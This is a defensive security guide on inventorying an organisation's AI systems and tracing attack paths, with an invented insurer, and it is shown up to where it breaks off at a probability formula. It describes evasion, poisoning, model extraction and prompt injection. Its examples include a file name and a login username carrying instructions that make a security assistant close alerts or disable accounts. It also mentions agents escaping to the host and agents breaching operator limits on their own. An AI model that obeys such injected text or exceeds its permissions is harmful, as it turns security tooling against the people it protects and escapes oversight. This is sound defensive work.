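# Mapping an organisation's AI vulnerabilities and preparing for AI-based attacks

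## What counts as an AI-based attack, and what is being defended

An AI-based attack is a cyberattack in which artificial intelligence is the target, the attacker's tool, or both. Organisations use products with machine-learning models to filter email, detect malicious software, score logins and sort security alerts, and an attacker who understands such a model can often make it err. Attackers also use AI to write convincing messages and rework malicious code. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, lists AI that carries out several stages of an attack with little human input as an emerging trend. To prepare, an organisation has to identify the AI systems it depends on, work out how someone could misuse them, and decide in advance how its staff will respond.

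### Attacks on AI and attacks using AI

"AI-based attack" can mean an attack on an AI system or an attack that uses AI, and writers often use one sense without mentioning the other. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) uses "AI attack" to mean the deliberate manipulation of an AI system so that it malfunctions. By that definition, a criminal who has a language model write fraudulent emails has not carried out an AI attack. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) use "AI-enabled" for attacks in which the attacker uses AI, even if the victim has none. Rescorla (2026) covers both senses in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explaining that attackers can construct inputs that make an AI system produce the results they want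 and can also use AI directly to mount attacks.

Within weeks, Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected to Comiter's term. In Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), he pointed out that security researchers already called these attacks "adversarial learning". Plainer labels avoid this dispute. *AI-based attack* covers both an *attack on AI* and an *attack using AI*. The first makes an organisation's own AI system err, leak or act for the attacker. In the second, AI does some of the attacker's work, whatever the target.

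Altering a malicious file so that a malware classifier misses it is an example of an attack on AI. The attacker pads or rearranges a program that the classifier flags as harmful, without changing what the program does, until the classifier rates it harmless. A patient person could do this by hand, without using AI.

In an attack that uses AI, the target company need not own a model. For example, an AI agent might scan the company's network, find a server with a known flaw, copy a password from it and use the password to open the file store. Simpler AI also helps attackers a good deal. GAO describes a case from February 2026 in which a person with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack. The attack reportedly used credentials stolen in past incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login factor turned on.

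In a third case, the attacker's AI manipulates the victim's AI into helping the attack. Suppose an attacking agent has reached one laptop and works out that a language model reads the company's alerts. It names a file with a message saying that the activity is an approved test and the alert should be closed. If the company's model obeys, it closes the alert on a real attack. A less direct version has already happened. GAO reports that in June 2026 investigators found a laboratory in which an attacker's AI agents collected new techniques from security research, tried malicious code against different security products and reported the results. Where such a product relies on a trained model, the attacker is in effect using AI to prepare an attack on AI.

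The distinction affects how a defender should respond. If an altered file has fooled a classifier, resetting passwords will not stop the classifier from passing the next such file. If an AI agent has broken in through an unpatched server, the server needs patching, and retraining a model will not help. In the combined case, the security team also cannot rely on the tool it would normally consult.

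Some AI incidents are not attacks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, without direction from the operator or an adversary. In the first hour, a security team may well be unable to tell that such an incident has no attacker.

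### The security stack and the models inside it

A hypothetical regional insurer has 900 employees and a security team of six. All figures about it are invented. Its *security stack* is the set of products and services it uses to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. An email filter inspects incoming messages. Software on each laptop and server monitors which programs run. An identity service checks passwords, second factors and whether a login looks unusual. Firewalls and sensors cover the network. All of these send records to a central store called a SIEM (security information and event management system), where analysts search the records and work through alerts.

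Much of this machinery runs on fixed rules, such as a list of addresses to block. Other parts contain a *detection model*, a machine-learning model that scores files, messages, logins or traffic as harmful or harmless. Its makers train it on examples they already know to be harmful or harmless, and it then gives each new item a score *s*, say between 0 and 1. The vendor or the security team sets a threshold *t*, and the product flags or blocks an item when *s* ≥ *t* and otherwise lets it through. A *false alarm* is a harmless item that the product flags or blocks, and a *miss* is a harmful item that it lets through.

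Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose the insurer's email filter handles 20,000 harmless and 20 harmful attachments a day. With *t* at 0.80, it catches 18 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which is 200. The analysts then have 218 flagged attachments to check, about 8% of them harmful. With *t* at 0.95, false alarms drop to 0.1%, or 20, but the filter catches only 14 harmful attachments and lets 6 through. About 41% of the flagged attachments are now harmful. Which setting is better depends on how much damage a miss does and how many alerts six people can read.

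An attacker needs to get only one file past the filter, not beat it on average. A file that scores 0.79 gets in at the first setting, and one that scores 0.94 gets in at the second. The higher threshold that saves the analysts work therefore also saves the attacker some, which is a reason to test a model at the threshold actually in use.

The newest part of the stack is usually a *security assistant*, a language-model system that reads alerts and logs for the security team. Some assistants also take actions, which makes them agents. NIST, NSA and CISA describe an agent system as at least one generative model together with software that equips it with tools. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model produces a request, such as one to search an employee's login records. The software runs the search and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce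 its next request, and this loop repeats until the task is done. An agentic offensive framework, which is attack software that plans and runs an intrusion, uses the same loop with different tools.

Four techniques account for most of what attackers try against such systems:

- *Evasion* is changing a harmful input so that a trained model scores it as harmless.
- *Poisoning* is corrupting the data a model learns from or looks up, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants.
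- *Model extraction* is querying a model often enough to build a working copy of it.
- *Prompt injection* is placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows them in place of its operator's.

The misleading file name in the third case above was a prompt injection. It could work because the assistant receives both its operator's instructions and the attacker's words as text. The terminology is still changing, particularly for agents. NIST (2026) released a new draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning on 9 November, which focuses on agentic systems, and is taking comments until 18 December.

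### Where the idea of mapping and planning came from

Comiter proposed in August 2019, before today's language-model assistants, that organisations should look for these weaknesses beforehand and write response plans for them. A conventional software vulnerability is a mistake in code that the vendor can patch, whereas a machine-learning model errs because of the way it learns. It extracts patterns from examples, and an input that departs from those patterns in a well-chosen way can produce an arbitrary result. Comiter held that nobody could repair this at the time, and so emphasised deciding where to use AI and preparing for its failure.

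The paper proposed a programme of "AI Security Compliance", modelled on the rules that protect card payments. Before building a system, an organisation would run a suitability test, asking what value the system adds, how easily an adversary could attack it, what damage would follow, what would be lost without it, and whether a method other than AI would work. Later stages would make attacks harder to carry out and prepare a response plan in advance. Comiter tried the test on a social network's filter for extremist content and concluded that a successful attack would at worst leave the network where it would have been with no filter. That conclusion seems too optimistic for the insurer's email filter, because employees who trust a filter open attachments they would otherwise have hesitated over.

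The next year, a Microsoft study, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), examined how prepared organisations were by interviewing 28 of them, 18 with more than 1,000 employees. At each one, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of machine-learning models and the person responsible for security. All 28 organisations called the security of their AI systems important, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts also assumed that well-known toolkits for building models were already secure against manipulation.

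The study reports its best-known figure in two ways. The introduction gives 25 of 28 organisations as lacking the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, while the findings give 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. Siva Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards security-conscious fields and left out startups, so it does not represent industry at large. Either figure supports the conclusion that most of the organisations they asked were unready.

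Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and two chose adversarial examples, the research term for inputs altered to fool a model. The interviewers suspected that these answers were influenced by Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had suspended after people corrupted its behaviour. The study is old enough that prompt injection was not among the choices, but its list of gaps is less dated. Responders had no playbooks for an attack on a model, and they did not know how to determine how far the damage reached or how to isolate a model that other systems depended on.

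Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked for a shared catalogue of attacks, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of intruders' techniques. Microsoft and MITRE published one, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations. It listed techniques against machine learning in ATT&CK's layout so that analysts would not have to learn a second scheme. Microsoft and MITRE included only techniques they judged effective against systems in real use.

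Two of Microsoft's observations from that work qualify Comiter's view that an attack on AI needs no hacking of the target. Attackers combined the new techniques with old ones such as phishing and moving from machine to machine, and they stole models mainly as a step towards evading them. An attack on a model may therefore first appear to a defender as an ordinary intrusion. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) modelled new conversations with practitioners on the 2020 interview study, and cites another study, with 72 participants, that likewise found low awareness of the threats.

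### NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile, the draft by Megas and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing to a current official scheme. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, grouped under govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each outcome, the draft describes what AI changes in three areas.

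*Secure* concerns the AI systems an organisation runs and their data and suppliers. One of the draft's examples is an insurer that uses AI to determine risk and premiums. *Defend* concerns the use of AI in security work, such as sifting large volumes of alerts and suggesting what to do during an attack. *Thwart* concerns resilience against attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues emphasise that such attacks can be fast, large-scale, easy to launch and adaptable, and they expect many to go undetected until defenders understand them better.

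Attacks on AI fall mainly under Secure, and attacks using AI under Thwart. The insurer's security assistant belongs under Defend because of the work it does, and also under Secure because somebody can attack it. Barbara Cuthill, one of the draft's authors, said in NIST's announcement that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three".

The draft proposes a priority for each outcome in each area, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). For example, knowing which services the organisation depends on gets a 1 under Secure, a 2 under Defend and a 3 under Thwart. For this outcome under Defend, the draft advises identifying which defences rely on AI, and using human checks and confidence thresholds before acting on their output. Megas and colleagues call the priorities subjective, based on field observation and expert opinion, so the insurer can use them as a checklist but should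 not treat them as a measurement of risk.

The Profile is still unfinished in December 2026. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller public draft for later in 2026. It held a workshop in January and three working sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the themes participants raised. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still showed the status "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November, and the 2025 text appears to be the only public draft.

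The "SI" on that page stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" on 29 September 2026. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions are unchanged for now, and Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". "Superintelligence" ordinarily refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but it doesn't have that meaning in NIST's recent documents, where an "SI system" may be a spam filter. A search of US guidance from late 2026 may miss relevant documents unless it includes both terms.

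### The order of work

The insurer first lists its AI systems, including models inside products it has bought, because it cannot test or protect a model it does not know it has. For each system, it then traces how an attacker could reach it and what the attacker would gain. Next, the team tests the systems. Detection models and security assistants need different tests, because a detection model returns a score, whereas a security assistant reads text and may act on it. The team uses the results to estimate which weaknesses attackers will target first and spends its limited money on countermeasures there.

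During an attack, analysts have to judge whether AI is involved, often with little evidence, and start containing the intrusion before they are sure. The insurer therefore writes one playbook for an intruder who uses AI against its network and another for an attack on its own models, and rehearses for an attack that requires both.

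## Finding the machine-learning systems in the security stack

Most of the trained models in a security stack came inside products that the organisation bought for other reasons, so its staff may never have counted them. The insurer's team starts with the products it knows about. For each one, it records the model's inputs and outputs, and what the product then does without human approval. These automatic actions deserve the most care because they largely determine what an attacker gains by fooling the model.

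### What the model in each layer does

An email filter takes in the sender's address and sending history, the wording of the message, its links and its attachments. It outputs a score or a category, such as spam or phishing. The product then delivers the message, adds a warning, moves it to a junk folder or holds it for review. Some filters also remove a message from inboxes hours after delivery, when new information changes its score.

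Security software on laptops and servers, known as the endpoint layer, often contains two models. One scores a program file before it runs, using the file's structure, the text inside it and the operating-system functions it calls. The other scores what running programs do, and might give a high score when a word processor starts a command shell. If either score is high, the software can block the file or stop the program, and some products also disconnect the machine from the network.

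Encryption hides most of the content of network traffic, so network detectors use records of which machine contacted which, when, and how much data passed. The model learns what is normal from weeks of these records, then scores how far current traffic departs from it. Harmless changes, such as a new backup job, can also score high, so security teams usually let these detectors raise alerts but not block traffic.

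In the identity layer, a login-risk scorer compares each login attempt with the account's history, including its usual device, location and hour, and assigns a risk level. A high level may block the login, and a medium one may trigger a request for a second factor. At a low level, some organisations accept a password alone. An inventory that lists only what each product blocks will omit this automatic effect of a low score.

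The same is true of fraud models. An insurer's fraud model takes in the amount claimed, the age of the policy, the claimant's history and perhaps photographs of the damage, and outputs a fraud score. High-scoring claims go to an investigator, but the claims system may pay low-scoring ones before any employee sees them. A security team can easily overlook this model because the claims department runs it.

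In alert handling, the security assistant takes in text from all the other layers and outputs summaries, verdicts and requests to tools. Its permissions determine which actions can follow, and they can range from reading logs to disabling an employee's account.

Sometimes one product produces the score and another acts on it. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, gives the example of a rule that suspends an access key after more than 50 failed content checks from one network address in ten minutes. The team therefore also has to ask which other systems use each score.

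The insurer has six systems of this kind, with invented details:

| System | Supplier | Automatic result | Outsiders who can influence its inputs | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Vendor's cloud service | Holds attachments that score at or above the threshold and delivers the rest | Anyone who can send an email | Block lists and bans on risky file types |
| Endpoint malware classifier | Vendor's software on each machine | Blocks and quarantines high-scoring files | Anyone who can get a file onto a machine | List of known malicious files |
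| Login-risk scorer | Identity provider's cloud service | Skips the second factor at low risk, requires it at medium, blocks at high | Anyone who can attempt a login | Second factor at every login |
| Network anomaly detector | Vendor's device, trained on the insurer's own traffic | Raises an alert | Anyone who controls a machine on the network | Firewall rules and manual log searches |
| Claims-fraud model | Built in-house from past claims | Pays small low-scoring claims and refers high-scoring ones | Policyholders and repair shops | Employees review every claim |
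| Security assistant | Vendor's software, using another company's language model | Sorts alerts, and can isolate laptops and disable accounts | Anyone whose words end up in an alert or log | Analysts handle alerts themselves |

### Ways of searching, and what each one misses

These six were the easy ones to find. OWASP warns that AI systems can be harder to discover than other IT assets, because they may run unseen inside existing applications and may not be labelled "AI". No single search finds them all, so the insurer combines several that miss systems for different reasons.

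Purchase records are the easiest place to begin. Invoices and contracts identify suppliers, and expense claims can reveal a subscription that one employee pays for by card. Purchase records don't show free tools, or a model inside a product that is invoiced only as "email security".

An organisation can fill that second gap by using a questionnaire to ask each supplier whether its product contains a trained model, what the model decides and whose model it is. The answers depend on who fills in the form. A salesperson, for example, may not know that a feature relies on another company's language model. Answers can also go out of date within a few months.

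Network traffic provides evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. The team searches its web and address-lookup logs for connections to known model services, such as the addresses programs use to reach a commercial language model. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile suggests sorting traffic into four groups: people inside the organisation, ordinary automated processes, AI tools, and everything from outside. The search misses a model that runs entirely on a laptop, and anything an employee does on a personal phone. It also misses most AI in cloud products. When the insurer's email vendor sends text to a language model, the request leaves from the vendor's data centre, so the insurer's logs show only a connection to the vendor.

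For software the insurer writes itself, the team can search its code repositories for machine-learning libraries, model files and keys to model services. This could find a claims-fraud model that nobody had mentioned. The search misses machine learning in bought products and in scripts that analysts keep on their laptops.

Machine accounts are the logins and access keys that programs use. An agent needs some form of access to read the customer database, so a list of these accounts and what each can reach should expose agents that left no other trace. The list can still miss agents, because they often use someone else's access. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, most respondents said AI agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. If an agent runs under a claims handler's login, for example, its activity appears to be the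 claims handler's.

Interviews can uncover some of what the logs miss, and they also show what people use a tool for. But employees may not know that a feature uses AI, and they may not admit to using a tool if they think it will get them in trouble.

### Features vendors switch on, and tools staff bring in

Most of these searches miss two kinds of system. One is the AI feature that a vendor adds to a product the organisation already has. If a routine update adds an assistant to the insurer's ticketing software, there is no new supplier or invoice, and the traffic goes to the same address as before. NIST's draft acknowledges that embedded AI, especially in bought products, makes an inventory hard to keep current. Somebody at the insurer can read the release notes and check the administrator's settings every month for new features. At contract renewal, the insurer can also ask the vendor to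 leave such features off until the insurer agrees to them.

The other is unapproved use by staff, often called shadow AI. According to ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*, Microsoft research in late 2025 found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Microsoft sells an approved alternative, so it has an interest in a high number, but its figures on motive are useful. It reports that 41% use such tools because they are familiar with them from home, and 28% say their employer offers no approved option.

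*Shadow IT*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), likewise treats the use of unapproved technology as rarely malicious and usually a sign that approved tools don't do the job. The insurer's team will therefore probably learn more in interviews by asking which tasks the official tools make difficult, and promising not to punish the answers, than by asking who has broken the policy. A ban alone is unlikely to end the use of shadow AI. The NCSC expects it to persist because staff adopt services faster than employers can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

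Approved AI tools belong in the inventory too, along with the data people put into them. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too* (Coker, 2026) describes a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 47% of security leaders reported that an AI tool had exposed sensitive data at their organisation. An approved tool was involved in 77% of those incidents.

### Survey evidence on how incomplete inventories are

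Surveys from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that many organisations don't know what AI they have. The exact percentages are weaker evidence, because companies that sell tools for finding or controlling AI paid for several of the surveys.

The most direct measure comes from the training organisation SANS. Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) reports that 63% of practitioners lack a clear view of which AI is in use and what it has access to. In the previous year's survey, the share was 56%. Backslash sponsored the survey and sells security for AI tools on employees' machines, the area it identifies as the blind spot.

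Agents seem to be the least visible part. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* reports the highest figure of the group. In the same survey, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have people review riskier ones, a rule they can hardly apply to an agent they don't know about. In BlackFog's survey, 56% of security leaders said agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls, and 32% could detect unapproved AI but not consistently stop it. Coker gives no sample size.

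*Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 235 security chiefs and other senior security leaders at large enterprises, 71% had AI tools that could reach core business systems, while 16% governed that access effectively. Saviynt, which sells identity-management software, produced the survey with Cybersecurity Insiders.

IBM's annual breach study, conducted by the Ponemon Institute, has a larger sample but covers only organisations that have suffered a breach. IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025) reports that 63% of the 600 organisations in the 2025 edition had no finished AI policy, and only 34% of those with a policy regularly audited for unapproved AI. The 2026 edition covered 602 organisations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Security Management's *Average Cost Of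 A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) reports that the share without AI governance rose to 68%, while the share that required IT approval before deploying AI fell from 45% to 38%.

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) also reports a fall in regular audits, from 34% to 29%. That comparison is doubtful, because the 34% counted only organisations that had a policy and the 29% may count all organisations in the study. ComplexDiscovery does set out the study's other limits: the sample is not statistical, it changes each year, and IBM sells products that the findings favour. The figures describe the organisations in the study, so the insurer cannot use them to work out how many systems it has missed.

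### Estimating what the search missed

The insurer can compare two of its own searches. Suppose it finds 15 AI systems across the company through purchase records and vendor questionnaires, and 12 through a separate search of traffic logs and machine accounts. Nine systems appear on both lists, so the insurer has found 15 + 12 − 9 = 18 different systems.

The overlap gives a clue to the total. The second search found 9 of the 15 systems on the first list, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the systems in the company, its 12 finds are 60% of the total, and the total is 20. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. With *n₁* and *n₂* as the numbers found by the two searches and *m* as the overlap, the estimate is

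*N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m* = 15 × 12 / 9 = 20.

The two searches found 18 systems, so the estimate suggests that about two are missing. This is rough because the counts are small. If the searches had shared eight systems, they would have found 19 in total, and the estimate would have been 22.5. If they had shared ten, they would have found 17, and the estimate would have been 18.

The calculation depends on the searches being independent, meaning that a system on the first list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, some systems are easy for any search to find. A large product with its own contract, network address and machine account will probably appear on both lists, while an obscure feature appears on neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In an extreme case, the insurer might have ten more systems that neither search could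 detect, such as assistants switched on inside existing products. The true total would then be 30, but the formula would still give 20.

The estimate can also be too high. If one search mostly finds paid products and the other mostly finds free ones, the overlap will be small whatever the total. With only five systems in common, the formula would give an estimate of 36 systems when the searches had found 22. Failing to notice that two names refer to the same product also reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

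For AI systems the first error seems more likely, since the systems that are hardest to find tend to be hard to find with every method. The insurer should therefore treat 20 as a low estimate. The formula also doesn't identify the missing systems, so the team's next step is to search differently, such as by interviewing people in departments where it has found few systems.

### What to record about each system

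A list of names won't help much during an attack. OWASP's guide proposes a very full record, covering model architecture, training methods, fairness tests and computing requirements among other things. Six people can't maintain that for 18 systems, and for bought products they could not obtain most of it. Eight fields cover what the team needs for tracing attacks and responding to them. The insurer's invented entry for its security assistant looks like this:

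| Field | Entry for the security assistant |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the security team, with a named deputy for nights and weekends |
| Supplier | Assistant vendor, plus the company that provides the language model |
| Model version | Vendor's release number known; language model's version unknown |
| Training and lookup data | Training data unknown; looks up past tickets and response procedures |
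| Who can influence the inputs | All employees, and anyone who can send an email or attempt a login |
| Permissions | Reads alerts and login records, isolates laptops, disables accounts |
| Fallback | Remove its access to tools; analysts work through alerts themselves |
| Logs | Text received, requests to tools and their results, kept for 90 days |

The owner should be a person. Under NIST's draft, a human should be responsible for what each AI system does, and OWASP adds that the record should include a backup contact. The record should also list lookup data, meaning the documents the system retrieves while it works, separately from training data. Someone who can edit one of those documents, such as an old ticket, may be able to change the assistant's answers without touching the model.

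Conventional software inventories rarely record who can influence a system's inputs, although attackers often compromise machine-learning systems through those inputs. The team should copy each system's permissions from the identity service rather than from the vendor's description, which may list less access than somebody granted during installation.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

The inventory lists the insurer's email filter but not the filter's components. An *AI bill of materials* is a structured record of the models, data, software and services that make up an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets an organisation check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its software. If researchers find a hidden weakness in a widely used base model, the insurer can search its bills of materials for products derived from that model.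 Without them, the insurer has to write to every vendor and wait for replies.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum set of elements in seven groups: the record itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance. The elements for each model include its name, version, producer, known limitations and any earlier model it came from. They also include a hash, a short value that is calculated from the model file and changes if anyone alters the file. These elements supplement those for ordinary software, which a group of national agencies updated in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

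The G7 elements are voluntary and have no field for how much a system can decide or do on its own, which the insurer badly needs to know. The group considered such a field and recognised its importance, but left it out, partly because countries may handle the matter differently. A vendor also could not know the insurer's thresholds, permissions and fallbacks, so a bill of materials can supplement the eight-field record but not replace it.

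Vendors mostly supply these records in one of two machine-readable formats. CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, lists a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model", with a model card attached. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a tool that scores bills of materials, for example, puts training techniques in the model card and lists each training dataset as a separate component of type "data". CycloneDX can also list an outside service that a product calls and describe the data sent to it, which suits products built on somebody else's language model.

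SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added separate AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0. It links a model to its data through relationships such as "trained on", and has fields for decision thresholds, sensitive personal data and autonomy, the last of which is missing from the G7 list. CycloneDX seems more convenient for tracing services, and SPDX for tracing data. The difference is small for a buyer, so the insurer should accept whichever format its vendor can keep up to date.

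### What a buyer can learn about a closed model

How much the insurer can fill in depends on its access. The No Starch Press chapter *AI Threats* distinguishes models that people can only send requests to from models whose training and production environments they can inspect. The claims-fraud model is of the second kind, so the insurer can list the past claims it learned from, the libraries in its code, where the model file is stored and who can replace it. The chapter states that most AI tools have an AI bill of materials, but a buyer should not count on receiving one while its elements remain voluntary.

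The email filter is closed. The insurer can see its inputs, its outputs and the settings the insurer controls. It can also ask the vendor who supplies the underlying model, whether the vendor trains on the insurer's mail, how the vendor announces changes and which logs the insurer can export, and preferably get the answers written into the contract. It can't inspect the training data or the model's internal values, and it has no model file to hash. The vendor could replace the model overnight, and the insurer would notice only if the results changed, which is one reason to test closed models regularly.

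The endpoint classifier falls between the two, because its model is stored on the insurer's own laptops. The team can hash each update and confirm that every laptop received the same one. That would expose a tampered copy on a single laptop, but not a flaw the vendor sent to everyone.

The G7 group says to write "unknown" where a version or hash isn't available. The insurer should do the same in its own record, because a blank wouldn't show whether anyone had asked. The team can then raise the question when the contract comes up for renewal.

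## Tracing how an attacker could reach and use each system

An intruder usually passes through several systems, but an inventory describes them one at a time. The insurer's team therefore turns its inventory into a graph, a diagram of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). An *attack path* is a series of connected edges on this graph, representing the steps from a first foothold to something of value.

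### Building the graph

The nodes are the insurer's systems, data stores and accounts, plus the groups of outsiders from the inventory, such as anyone who can send an email. The graph has three kinds of edge:

- *Can influence the input of*: someone who controls one node can change what the other reads.
- *Can act on*: one node can change the other, run programs on it or use its access.
- *Shares a model or supplier with*: one trick, or one failure at a supplier, may affect both nodes.

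An attacker moves along influence and action edges, which have a direction. A sharing edge affects how likely an attacker is to get past both of the products it connects, though it isn't a route between them.

The team starts with the assets whose loss would harm the insurer most: the customer database, claims payments and employees' ability to log in. Working backwards from these saves effort, because even 30 nodes have 870 possible one-way connections, most of which don't exist. For each one, the team uses the permissions in the inventory to find which accounts and systems can act on it. It then finds who can influence those systems' inputs, and continues backwards until it reaches an outsider.

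The team adds sharing edges last, using the supplier and model fields and any AI bills of materials. If a vendor hasn't disclosed whose model it uses, a dotted edge is better than none. Most employees' laptops can share one node because they are alike, but the six analysts' laptops need their own, since an intruder could reach more from them.

Detection models need slightly different treatment. An attacker can get past the email filter without taking control of it, because the filter only has to miss a harmful file. The team therefore also marks each detection model as a gate on the edge it guards. Part of the insurer's invented graph looks like this:

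| From | Edge | To | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can send an email | Can influence the input of | Employee's inbox | Email filter |
| Employee's inbox | Can act on, if the employee opens an attachment | Employee's laptop | Endpoint classifier |
| Employee's laptop | Can act on | Employee's account | None |
| Claims handler's account | Can act on | Customer database | None |
| Anyone who can attempt a login | Can influence the input of | Login records | None |
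| Login records | Can influence the input of | Security assistant | None |
| Employee's account | Can act on | Past tickets | None |
| Past tickets | Can influence the input of | Security assistant | None |
| Security assistant | Can act on | Employees' accounts and laptops | None |
| Policyholders | Can influence the input of | Claims payments | Claims-fraud model |
| Email filter | Shares a model with (unconfirmed) | Endpoint classifier | Not applicable |

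An attacker can use one path in this table without breaking in. Anyone on the internet can type into the username box on the insurer's login page. The identity service records the failed attempt, the security assistant reads the record, and the assistant can disable accounts. If an attacker enters an instruction instead of a name and the assistant follows it, employees lose access to their accounts. Someone reviewing the products separately could easily miss this path because each of the three connections is reasonable on its own.

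Another path is a feedback loop, in which each successful false claim can make the next one easier. A policyholder submits a small false claim, the fraud model gives it a low score, and the claims system pays. If the insurer later retrains the model on past claims and counts this one as honest, the model may become more tolerant of similar claims.

### Matching the graph to known techniques

The graph shows where an attacker could go, but not how they would get there. The team can look up the methods in MITRE ATLAS, the successor to the threat matrix that Microsoft and MITRE published in 2020. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, ATLAS groups these methods, called techniques, by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at each stage. Some techniques have sub-techniques. ATLAS also lists mitigations and case studies of attacks.

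The ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 version, and Vectra AI lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques for November. The catalogue is larger now. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with member companies, which finished a phase in April 2026, contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The November count probably includes some of these, so adding the two numbers would overstate the total. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so the insurer should note which version it used.

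Many of the additions concern agents. An unofficial guide, *MITRE ATLAS*, lists two from February 2026. In "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", an attacker releases a harmful tool for other people's agents to use. In "Escape to Host", an agent's tool runs code that breaks out of its isolated environment onto the host machine.

Three ATLAS techniques fit the insurer's graph as follows:

- *Craft Adversarial Data* belongs on the edge from email senders to the inbox. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat data, reproduces ATLAS's description of the preparation, which is model extraction. An attacker who subscribed to the same email filter could copy its model without contacting the insurer, alter a file until the copy passes it, and then send the insurer a single email.
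- *Prompt injection* belongs on the edge from login records to the security assistant, and is what makes the username attack possible.
- *Escape to Host* adds an edge, from the assistant to the server that runs its tools. The permissions list would not reveal this edge, because nobody granted the access.

ATLAS also rates how much evidence supports each technique. A "feasible" rating means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users sort techniques by their evidence rating. The filter can help the team decide what to read about first, but it doesn't measure the insurer's own exposure, because even a well-documented attack on chatbots matters little to a company that doesn't have a chatbot.

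The insurer needs ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusion techniques, for the other edges, such as the one from a laptop to its owner's account. The two catalogues now overlap somewhat. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in the ATT&CK version released on 13 October, and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, a review of ATLAS and other frameworks by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), places ATLAS among the three sources with the most AI-specific guidance and credits it with detailed coverage of attackers' goals and steps. The review also finds that the frameworks often lack fine-grained actions for response playbooks, adequate coverage of weaknesses in the supply of data, code and models, and ways to establish a model's normal behaviour and notice when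 it drifts. The insurer can therefore use ATLAS to help label an edge, but not to decide how to respond when someone uses that edge.

One of CoSAI's recommendations is less convincing, because it asks for ATLAS to be developed to cover poisoning, prompt injection and evasion, all of which ATLAS already lists. A similar caution applies to *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), which collects 93 threats from ATLAS, an incident database and research papers, partly by having a language model read more than 300 articles. The paper reports that ATLAS misses several threats, including theft of commercial language models through their query interfaces. But ATLAS does describe copying a model through queries, so at least that gap may concern a variant more than a whole class of attack.

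### The probability of a path

Once the edges represent steps that an attacker can take, security researchers call the diagram an attack graph. The team can give each step a probability of success and multiply along the path. For a path with steps *A₁*, *A₂* and *A₃*, the rule is

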